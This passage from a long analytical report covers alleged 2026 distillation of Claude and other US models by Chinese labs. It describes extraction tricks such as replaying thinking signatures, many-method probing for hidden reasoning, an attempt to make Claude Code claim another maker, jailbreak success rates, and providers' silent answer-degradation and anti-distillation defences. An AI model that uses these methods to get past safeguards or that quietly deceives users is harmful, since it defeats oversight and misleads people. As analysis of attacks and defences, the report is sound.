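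The extraction took advantage of how Claude handles long conversations. Claude's API withholds the full reasoning and returns a reference to it, called a thinking signature. The customer's software sends the signature back with the next request so Claude can look up its earlier reasoning and continue. Moonshot saved the signatures and, in new sessions, got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used the same method. Another laboratory, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 requests, using a different method in each to try to get the reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory used the methods that worked in a larger campaign.

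### What the customers gave away

Kimi users had agreed to let Moonshot handle their questions. If Anthropic is right, those questions could also pass through a reseller with its own reasons to keep copies before reaching an American company. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about this. It says the practices are probably inconsistent with privacy law and the laboratories' own terms.

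Some of the forwarded material was extremely sensitive. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned enterprise revealed working passwords and internal code from several Chinese companies. Some requests that DeepSeek forwarded exposed login details for a Russian government database, and others came from engineers building a tool to compare people's movements with police records. The people under surveillance hadn't agreed to any of this and couldn't avoid it.

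Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached MiMo through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic has no indication that the sessions exposed Americans' data.

Anthropic knows these details because it could examine the conversations, and it says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, so a Chinese official would have good reason to worry. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter who say China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the forwarded data. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to assess how serious the leak was, according to *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題*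 (2026), a summary of Western reports by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that the investigation does not focus on Alibaba's larger campaign. That makes sense if the regulator cares mainly about Chinese data leaving the country, since Anthropic didn't accuse Alibaba of forwarding its customers' conversations.

The investigation suggests that the regulator took Anthropic's privacy accusation seriously, though it is not a finding against either company. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry, by contrast, had called the U.S. government's distillation charges baseless in fact and in law. Chinese data law may also deter forwarding more effectively than Anthropic can, because the regulator has power over the laboratories, while Anthropic can only close their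 accounts.

### What the bans achieved

Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide who ran them. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of its accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so closing them may have inconvenienced all three labs, but each lab could buy access elsewhere.

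Anthropic knew enough about the campaign by 10 June to describe it to the Senate, but its count of Alibaba's traffic runs to the end of July. All three laboratories in the February disclosure also appear in the September one.

Banned operators can return quickly, as a case unrelated to distillation shows. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the relays it used. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through partner services that don't retain the content of requests, which left Anthropic with less to investigate.

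Account bans are even less effective against a laboratory that gets its data from other people's conversations. SenseTime doesn't need a Claude account to read a transcript it has bought. Anthropic can ban the reseller that recorded it, which cuts off future supply, but the files already sold remain useful. Some relays also run on API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so blocking a key can interrupt the victim's business as well as the thief's.

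Anthropic can close the accounts that forwarded requests pass through, but those accounts are hard to find. Moonshot spread its 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That comes to fewer than six requests per account per day. The requests were about whatever Kimi's customers needed, so they lacked the narrow, repetitive subject matter that exposed earlier campaigns. A ban also does Moonshot little harm, because it can have Kimi answer its customers, as they expect, until it gets new accounts.

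Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. This should make it harder for a laboratory to move its traffic to accounts that Anthropic has missed, but the laboratory can continue to collect data during the investigation.

The bans may have reduced how much Alibaba took, but nobody knows how much it would have taken without them. Anthropic could give a better idea by publishing daily traffic before and after it closed the first pool. The only laboratory that Anthropic describes as giving up on a target, Zhipu, did so because of safeguards rather than bans. It tried to collect solutions to hacking exercises from Claude Fable, found that the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which its employees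 had judged to have weaker safeguards.

### Why the counts grew

The September counts add up to nearly twelve times the total that Anthropic reported in February.

| Disclosure | Laboratories | Period covered | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3 | not published | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| June 2026 | 1 | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
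| September 2026 | 7, with counts for 5 | parts of March to July | about 190 million | no total published |

Better detection explains some of the increase. In February Anthropic reported no forwarding or purchased transcripts, but it may not have known about them. The order of disclosure can also differ from the order of events. The Xiaomi traffic dates from March and April, before most of the period covered by the June letter, but appears only in the September figures.

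Detection is unlikely to explain everything, however, because DeepSeek was almost certainly using Claude much more by the summer. It went from 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. Even if Anthropic had missed nine-tenths of DeepSeek's earlier traffic, the true figure would have been 1.5 million, which DeepSeek exceeded in less than two days at its July rate. Some of the July requests came from customers whom DeepSeek was serving with Claude, but Anthropic forbids that use too, and it can also produce training data.

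The amount of new training data probably grew more slowly than the number of exchanges. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges made over ten days in June, but most of them were requests to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already captured. A laboratory that collects an answer, has Claude clean it up and then has Claude grade it produces one training example from three exchanges.

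## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable while developing Kimi K3, which it had launched the week before. He wrote, "We have information", according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

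According to Deutsche Welle, Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built an internal system to distill American models on a large scale, and that the system switched between means of access to avoid detection. He added that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were an option, and so was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which companies need a licence to export controlled goods. Officials avoided condemning distillation or open models in general. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios describes legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation. In *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, Schwartz quotes an official who called the Entity List discussions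 preliminary.

Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, wrote sarcastically on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". The Chinese embassy in Washington called it "entirely unfounded". On 27 July, China's commerce ministry also pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

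### Fable's first release

Xian left out three days in June. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It also launched Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, for a small group of approved users.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched them off for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

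| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| 15 or 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights, and China's commerce ministry replies |

Moonshot therefore had about five weeks between Fable's first release and K3's launch, although Fable was unavailable for 19 of those days. Because Anthropic had turned the model off, the order stopped resellers from selling access to it during that time, which account bans had failed to do. But the order also cut off Anthropic's legitimate customers, and it couldn't recover any answers that a distiller had already saved.

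Three days can be enough to matter because a laboratory that already has accounts can start collecting at once. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic later counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot from May to July, or about 250,000 a day. The next table shows what Moonshot could have collected at that rate if it had sent every request to Fable and received 2,000 tokens per answer. Fortune (2026) gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens.

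| Period | Days | Exchanges | Output tokens | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | 3 | 750,000 | 1.5 billion | $75,000 |
| 1 to 15 July | 14 | 3.5 million | 7 billion | $350,000 |

Moonshot surely sent some of its requests to older models, but it could also have sent far more than its daily average on the days when Fable was available. Alibaba's campaign allegedly reached nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, and three days at that rate would produce twice as much text as the table's total.

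However, some of the answers would have come from the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable can pass it requests on certain sensitive subjects, such as hacking. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from legost.in, lists model distillation among those subjects. If that is right, a distiller whom Anthropic detected would have got answers from the weaker model.

Moonshot certainly had results from Fable before K3's full release. K3's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives Fable's score on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, Moonshot's in-house programming test, and reports that Fable handed 13 of the 80 tasks to another model and refused one. Since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, either Moonshot got around the restriction or someone elsewhere ran the test for it. Moonshot says a third party ran a separate test on its behalf. But even at 100 exchanges per task, the in-house test would need only 8,000 exchanges, and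 running it doesn't mean Moonshot trained on the answers.

### Where Fable's answers could have entered

Moonshot trained K3 in stages, and Fable's outputs would have been more useful at some of them than at others. The first and longest stage was initial training on a huge body of text. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek's V3, so each token takes roughly 2.8 times as much computation. V3's initial training took 2.664 million chip-hours. Training K3 on the same amount of text, with the same chips and efficiency, would take:

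$$2.664\text{ million}\times\frac{104}{37}\approx 7.5\text{ million chip-hours}$$

That is about five months on a cluster the size of DeepSeek's. Moonshot may have had faster chips and more of them, but it probably also used more text. The company is very unlikely to have started this stage after 9 June and still had time for everything that follows it. So Xian was right that Moonshot couldn't have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers.

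But distillation can start from a model that has already been trained. Training K3 on the 8.5 billion tokens in the table, in a single pass, would take about two hours on the same cluster. Moonshot would have needed much longer to collect, clean and test the data than to train on it.

Supervised fine-tuning came next. Moonshot could have used answers collected in June at this stage, if it hadn't already finished it. Answers collected in July would have come late, because a lot of reinforcement learning followed. According to Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of the model, one for each combination of three fields (general work, acting as an agent, and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort.

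Fable could also have helped with reinforcement learning by writing tasks or grading K3's attempts. This fits the July dates better, because new grades can affect a model immediately, without Moonshot having to repeat an earlier stage of training.

Finally, Moonshot combined the nine specialists into a single model. arxiviq's *Kimi K3* also calls this step distillation, but the teachers were Moonshot's own specialists. The student model wrote an answer and received a reward based on the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigned to it. Claude's API doesn't provide those probabilities, so Fable could not have served as a teacher in the same way.

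Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), suggests that K3 was already good at programming before it was finished. According to the post, an early version did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, late in development. The post gives no date. If the kernel work was done before 9 June, training on Fable's outputs can't explain that ability.

### How much Fable could have changed

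K3's test scores don't show which model's outputs it was trained on. On FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software engineering, K3 scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Fable and 66.7 for Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5% without tools, behind Fable's 53.3% and Opus 4.8's 49.8%.

A model trained on recordings of Fable writing software might well have this profile, since models learn working habits from such recordings better than they learn facts. But a laboratory that concentrated its own reinforcement learning on coding could get the same result. Moonshot also says that users will notice a gap between K3 and Fable. In April, the State Department told its embassies that distilled models look comparable on "select benchmarks" without matching the original's full performance. K3 fits that description, but so would any model from a laboratory with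 less money that tried hard to do well on benchmarks.

K3's progress also has good explanations that don't involve Fable. K3 uses about three times as many parameters per token as its predecessor K2, and Moonshot estimates that changes to the design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning computation into ability. If Kratsios's accusation about chips is true, distillation is less necessary to explain K3's progress, because a company with enough GB300s could have achieved more through its own training.

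Fable's answers could have improved K3's planning, tool use and coding style, but they probably weren't the main reason K3 was good. Older Claude models may well have contributed more. Moonshot had already collected 3.4 million exchanges by February in its earlier campaign, and had months to learn what helped. The accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore much better supported than the one that it distilled Fable for K3. The government could strengthen the Fable accusation by publishing the dates and volume of Moonshot's Fable traffic.

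### What a sanction can reach

On 27 July, five days after Kratsios's post, Moonshot published K3's full weights and the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without contacting Moonshot. Just Security recommends gradually escalating penalties against distillers, including three that the government could use without a new law.

| Penalty | What it would restrict | What it would leave alone |
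|---|---|---|
| Entity List | exports of controlled American goods and technology to Moonshot | Americans' use of K3 |
| Blocking sanctions under emergency powers | payments and most other dealings between Americans and Moonshot | copies of K3 on other people's computers |
| Securities ban | Americans' trading in Moonshot's listed shares, if it has any | Moonshot's products and its Chinese funding |

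The Entity List would make it harder for Moonshot to get the chips for its next model. Blocking sanctions would do more immediate damage, because Moonshot sells access to K3 and had annual recurring revenue of more than $200 million, according to its financial adviser. The securities ban would have little effect on Moonshot because it was still raising money privately. It raised $2 billion in May, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent.

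None of these penalties would erase copies of K3 that have already been downloaded, and it is unclear whether blocking sanctions would stop Americans from using them. The government could argue that Moonshot still has an interest in K3 because it released the weights under its own licence. But the emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and a user could argue that this exemption covers weights published on the internet.

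K3's size gives the government more influence over it than over a small model. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. Ji and Pedone (2026), in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, quote an estimate of $4 million to $6 million for each rack of suitable Nvidia hardware. Few companies will spend that much, so most will rent K3 from a hosting company. American hosts would probably obey an order to stop offering it, which could remove K3 from most of the American market while leaving it available elsewhere. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that publishing the weights lets K3 spread well beyond Moonshot's computers.

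The weights also make K3 an unusually good teacher model for distillation. They give developers the token probabilities that Claude's API withholds, which can help to train a model small enough for ordinary hardware. If K3 did learn something from Fable, other developers can now train it into their own models without a Claude account, and a sanction on Moonshot wouldn't prevent this.

### American companies that use Chinese models

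Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the U.S. government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, arguing that losing it would make American companies less competitive. China's commerce ministry cited their appeal in its 27 July statement because it helped the ministry's case, but American companies do rely on these models. Fortune reports that the programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work.

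Cost is an obvious reason. A start-up that needs a billion output tokens a month would pay $50,000 for them at Fable's July price.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of a billion output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $50,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $15,000 |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.AI | $4.40 | $4,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $870 |

The start-ups could also point out that American businesses lost access to Fable overnight in June because of an order aimed at foreigners. A company that has downloaded an open model doesn't face that risk, because neither the developer nor its government can switch the model off.

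These arguments don't establish whether Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms. If it did, part of the price difference may reflect research that Anthropic paid for, and American customers are benefiting from that research too. But the government could restrict Moonshot's access to chips without stopping anyone from using K3. That would address most of the start-ups' objection and fit the administration's stated support for open-weight models.

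Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. This supports the Chinese ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models. It also shows that a teacher model's influence is hard to contain. If K2.5 learned from Claude, some of what it learned may have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines having to breach Anthropic's terms.

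### Do distilled models lose their teacher's safeguards?

Anthropic argued in its February disclosure that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is plausible because a distiller who wants coding skill collects successful coding sessions and has little reason to collect refusals. The distilled model could then learn the original model's capabilities without learning to refuse harmful requests.

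The Shanghai experiment is one of the few direct tests because it compared the same model before and after distillation. The model's overall safety score fell only slightly, though distillation on a much larger set of answers might lower it more.

Tests of finished Chinese models have produced more alarming numbers. *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*, published in January 2025 by researchers at the networking company Cisco, describes a test of 50 harmful prompts on several models, using an automated method for getting around safeguards. All 50 worked on DeepSeek's R1, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview. In September 2025 the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents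 built on the updated R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

DeepSeek's safeguards were clearly weak, but these comparisons don't show that distillation was the cause. In Cisco's test, 96% of the prompts also worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 and 86% worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o, both U.S. models. The U.S. agencies list GPT-4o among the models DeepSeek distilled. If R1 did learn from GPT-4o, little protection could have been lost in the process. The difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview suggests that safeguards depend heavily on how much work a developer puts into them.

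These results also date from 2025 and concern a different company, so they don't show how safe K3 is. Moonshot's own tests measured K3's hacking ability, not how readily it would use that ability. According to arxiviq's summary, K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software but failed to produce a working attack in 75% of a set of harder tasks that involved taking control of an operating system's core. Independent testers would need to give K3 harmful requests and compare its answers with those of a version trained without Claude's outputs. Only Moonshot could supply that version.

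Teaching an open-weight model to refuse offers limited protection, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should protect for longer, since a user would then have to teach the model the missing skill.

Moonshot, which Washington accuses of spreading unsafe models, tried this with K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

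But the previous model had scored only 33%. Removing the material cut the improvement by 9.5 points, from 57.5 to 48, or about a sixth. Much of the rest probably came from K3.1 Pro's general skill at programming, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers.

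## The joint advisory of September 2026 and defences built into the answers

In advisory AA26-251A, issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Among other measures, they recommend that American AI companies quietly give suspected distillers answers that are less useful as training data.

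### What the agencies reported and what they inferred

The advisory's most specific claims are about which American models each company used. The dates in the DeepSeek entry contradict each other. The other five entries are listed below.

| Company | Period | American models | What the company improved, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families | Kimi K2 and K3 |
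| Alibaba | late 2025 | several Claude models, GPT-5 | software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models, several versions of GPT-5 | coding and agentic work in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies probably drew on more than Anthropic's findings. They cover three other model families, and much of the activity they describe predates the months covered by Anthropic's September counts. They also name StepFun, which Anthropic didn't, but not Xiaomi or SenseTime, which it did. But some of their details, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, closely match Anthropic's February disclosure, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

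The lists seem poorly checked. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-3, whose original versions OpenAI withdrew from its API in January 2024, well before the campaign's stated start. MiniMax released M2 three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so only a later version of M2 could have learned from it. These problems make the lists poor evidence of whether one particular model learned from another, though they don't clear the companies.

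The entries contain no prompts, account records or daily volumes. The agencies repeat Michael Kratsios's July charge about K3. They say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data but do not say how much or when.

The MiniMax entry helps clarify how much of MiniMax's traffic was ordinary programming, which Anthropic's February disclosure left open. The agencies say the company used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for internal software development. They also say it tried to trick Claude Code into identifying as a MiniMax product. Ordinary programming therefore probably accounts for some of the 13 million exchanges, though an ordinary programmer would have no obvious reason to attempt that trick.

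One of the advisory's broadest claims, that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", is an inference. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. Awareness is quite plausible, since Chinese researchers describe distilling American models in published papers that any official could read. But it is a much weaker charge than direction, and the government documents that Reuters reviewed don't call for distilling American models.

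The agencies also say that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Scale shows that a company thought the data was worth a lot of effort. To show that the data was the core of its work, the agencies would have to compare it with everything else the company did, including initial training, its own reinforcement learning and research on model design. They would have to do this for each company, because StepFun and Alibaba may depend on American outputs to very different degrees.

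### A model that OpenAI gives away

Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists its terms as the Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy. The licence allows "broad use, modification, and redistribution, including commercial use", according to OpenAI's help page. Under the two-sentence usage policy, users need only "comply with all applicable law" (OpenAI, *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*).

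Neither document forbids training a competing model or using GPT-oss-20b in China. Moonshot was therefore free to distil it, unless doing so broke some law, and the agencies don't name one in the entry. They describe distillation as legitimate in general, but here they listed a permitted case among the malicious ones. Including it needlessly helps China's commerce ministry, which rejects the whole accusation.

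It is also unclear how the agencies know about this use. OpenAI doesn't offer the model through its API and doesn't receive the data that people send to their own copies, so its records wouldn't show what Moonshot did. The information may have come from a company that hosts the model or from something Moonshot published.

Without GPT-oss-20b, Moonshot's list has 17 entries, and most are closed models whose owners do restrict such use. But the list evidently records which models Moonshot used, rather than which terms it broke.

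### Detection and shared intelligence

The agencies recommend that American companies detect distillers, alter the answers sent to them, and share intelligence about them. CyberInsider lists signs of distillation, including business-sized traffic from a consumer subscription, automated activity around the clock, and one account used from several internet addresses. All of these have innocent explanations. For example, a programmer may leave a coding agent running overnight and then log in from a train. The signs are more convincing in combination, especially when many accounts show the same pattern.

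Sharing intelligence matters because the Chinese companies allegedly divide their requests among many sellers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe central systems that choose a route for each request, partly by price, and automatically remove information that could identify the sender. They say StepFun in particular spreads its sessions over a pool of employee accounts.

But the agencies don't specify who should bring the competing companies together or what legal protection they would have, SecureWorld notes, and antitrust law may limit what they can share. Providers would also be sharing suspicions, so if one wrongly flagged a company, all the others could come to suspect it too.

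### Worse answers without notice

A banned distiller knows it needs a new account, and Alibaba allegedly moved to another pool of accounts soon after Anthropic banned the first. Response alteration is meant to avoid this by leaving the account open and making the answers it collects less valuable. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the idea as treating a model's outputs as a route by which valuable material leaves the company.

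The agencies suggest that a provider could reduce the depth of the model's reasoning, pass the request to a less capable model, have the model reach the correct answer by a different path, or vary the model's style.

Shallower reasoning should do the most damage to a distiller, because the step-by-step working is what makes a reasoning model's output so valuable. It also does the most damage to honest users flagged by mistake, since a model that reasons less makes more errors on hard problems. Varying the style barely affects those users, but it probably doesn't protect much either. It may keep a student model from copying the teacher's tone, but Moonshot and Alibaba had little interest in Claude's tone.

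I doubt that alternate correct paths would help much. If they are clumsier, the student model may learn a worse method. But seeing several correct ways to solve similar problems may also make the student more adaptable, in which case the provider has improved the data.

The agencies want providers to make these changes without telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would change accounts or providers. This makes sense, but the agencies also say the Chinese companies have quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. A laboratory that collects millions of answers can score a sample every day and notice when the scores fall. An architect or a student who asks Claude a few questions a week can't do that, so the honest people affected by mistake may take the longest to notice.

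Providers already use at least one undisclosed defence of this general kind. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leak of Claude Code's source code showed Anthropic's API silently inserting descriptions of fake tools into some sessions. Anyone who recorded those sessions for training would also have collected the false descriptions.

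The agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators. They think providers should tell these people about any changes, because others rely on the conclusions they publish about the model. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model scores 60%. If the provider uses the weaker model to answer a quarter of the questions, the evaluator will measure 75%. The evaluator would have little reason to suspect that score, and would report that the model is less dangerous than it is.

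Evaluators are also unusually likely to trigger the alarm, as Khilar's experiment showed, because they send long series of similar questions, often from several accounts. A provider can exempt the evaluators it knows about, but that leaves out a doctoral student who tests Claude from an ordinary account. An exemption also gives distillers a reason to pose as researchers, as fraudsters have already done to get discounts from Anthropic.

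### Hiding the reasoning

The most common defence built into the answers is to withhold some information from every customer, so the provider doesn't have to decide who is a distiller. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI's reasoning models and recent versions of Claude give customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities, partly because outsiders can use them to extract information about the model.

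Hiding a model's reasoning also hides it from honest customers. On its *gpt-oss-20b* page, OpenAI advertises full access to the model's reasoning, saying this makes debugging easier and increases trust in the outputs. Users of OpenAI's closed models don't get those advantages. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a tax rule from a closed model may not be able to find where the reasoning went wrong.

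Reasoning summaries that help explain an answer may also help train another model. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that approximate reasoning reconstructed from summaries and final answers improved a student model about as much as the full traces, once the student had also gone through reinforcement learning. They disclosed their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing.

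Providers could reveal even less, but legitimate customers may need the same details as distillers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. A distiller may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would make it less useful to both. Even if a provider hides how its model found an answer, it still has to give paying customers the answer itself.

### Answers that teach less

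Some researchers have tried to produce reasoning that customers can use but a student model can't easily learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method. A language model often has several acceptable choices for the next token, and the provider chooses among them partly by how much each would harm a student model trained on it.

The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. Training the proxy on a token *v* moves its parameters in the direction that makes *v* more likely. If $\ell$ measures the proxy's errors on a set of problems and $\theta$ is its parameters, then a small training step changes those errors in proportion to

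$$\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \nabla \log p_\theta(v)\big\rangle$$

A positive value means that learning *v* makes the proxy worse. Calculating this separately for every token would be far too slow, since a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000. But the same quantity also measures how much more likely *v* becomes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction that increases its errors. The provider can therefore make one slightly worse copy of the proxy in advance, then compare the two copies' probabilities for all the tokens at once:

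$$\Delta(v)=\frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(v)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(v)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the size of the change to the copy. The teacher then chooses its next token with probability

$$q(v)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where τ is the temperature. The first term favours tokens the teacher would normally choose, and the second favours tokens that the worse copy likes more than the original does. The provider sets the strength λ. At zero, the teacher answers normally.

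Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, using a teacher with 7 billion parameters. The student was a Llama model and the proxy a Qwen model, so the protection worked on a student that didn't closely resemble the proxy. At one setting, the teacher still got 70% of problems right, but training on its answers left the student worse than before distillation. When the researchers instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% to harm the student as much. At milder settings, Libon and colleagues put the student's loss of accuracy at roughly 40% for a 20% loss for the teacher.

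Even the milder loss is very large for a commercial product. Javaheri and colleagues think a 10% relative loss would probably stop a provider from using the method.

Accuracy also doesn't capture all of the damage to the teacher's answers. In one published example, from a setting with 70.8% accuracy, the teacher was asked to work out a painter's monthly sales. Its answer began with the word "fiber" repeated and an apology that it wasn't designed to help with sales calculations, followed by a correct solution. At a much stronger setting, it wrote at length about rodents and alcohol, with stray Chinese characters, before correctly calculating how many beetles the birds in a forest eat. A test that checks only the final number would mark both answers correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure whether the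 reasoning is fluent and usable.

Other methods rewrite the reasoning after the teacher has finished. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) puts each conclusion before the steps that support it, an order people often find easier to follow. A language model that learns to write this way has to state each conclusion before working it out, which it does badly on hard problems. This seems to me the most attractive of the proposals for honest users, although a distiller can notice the unusual order just as easily.

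*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a larger effect. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, students trained on its rewritten traces scored about 10%, close to random guessing. Changing 30 tokens in each trace had little effect, so a provider may have to alter a lot of text for real protection. Larger changes are easier to notice, a problem that *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) addresses by concentrating the changes in the few parts of a trace that matter most for learning.

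Most of these experiments assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues found that even ordinary cleaning of the collected text recovered a significant part of the accuracy the student had lost to antidistillation sampling. They worry that companies and regulators will rely on defences that have passed only easy tests. A defence that people wrongly trust could be worse than none, because it reduces the pressure to develop a better one.

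Javaheri and colleagues raise a more serious problem. Researchers usually measure the student right after distillation, but a real laboratory would go on to train it with reinforcement learning. Javaheri's team tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths on a student with half a billion parameters.

| Relative loss of accuracy for the teacher | Student after further reinforcement learning |
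|---|---|
| 10% | almost as good as a student trained on unaltered answers |
| 30% | almost as good as a student trained on unaltered answers |
| 86% | still clearly worse |

At the two weaker settings, the student also outperformed one trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the distiller still gained from the altered answers. The strongest setting worked only because it made the teacher so bad.

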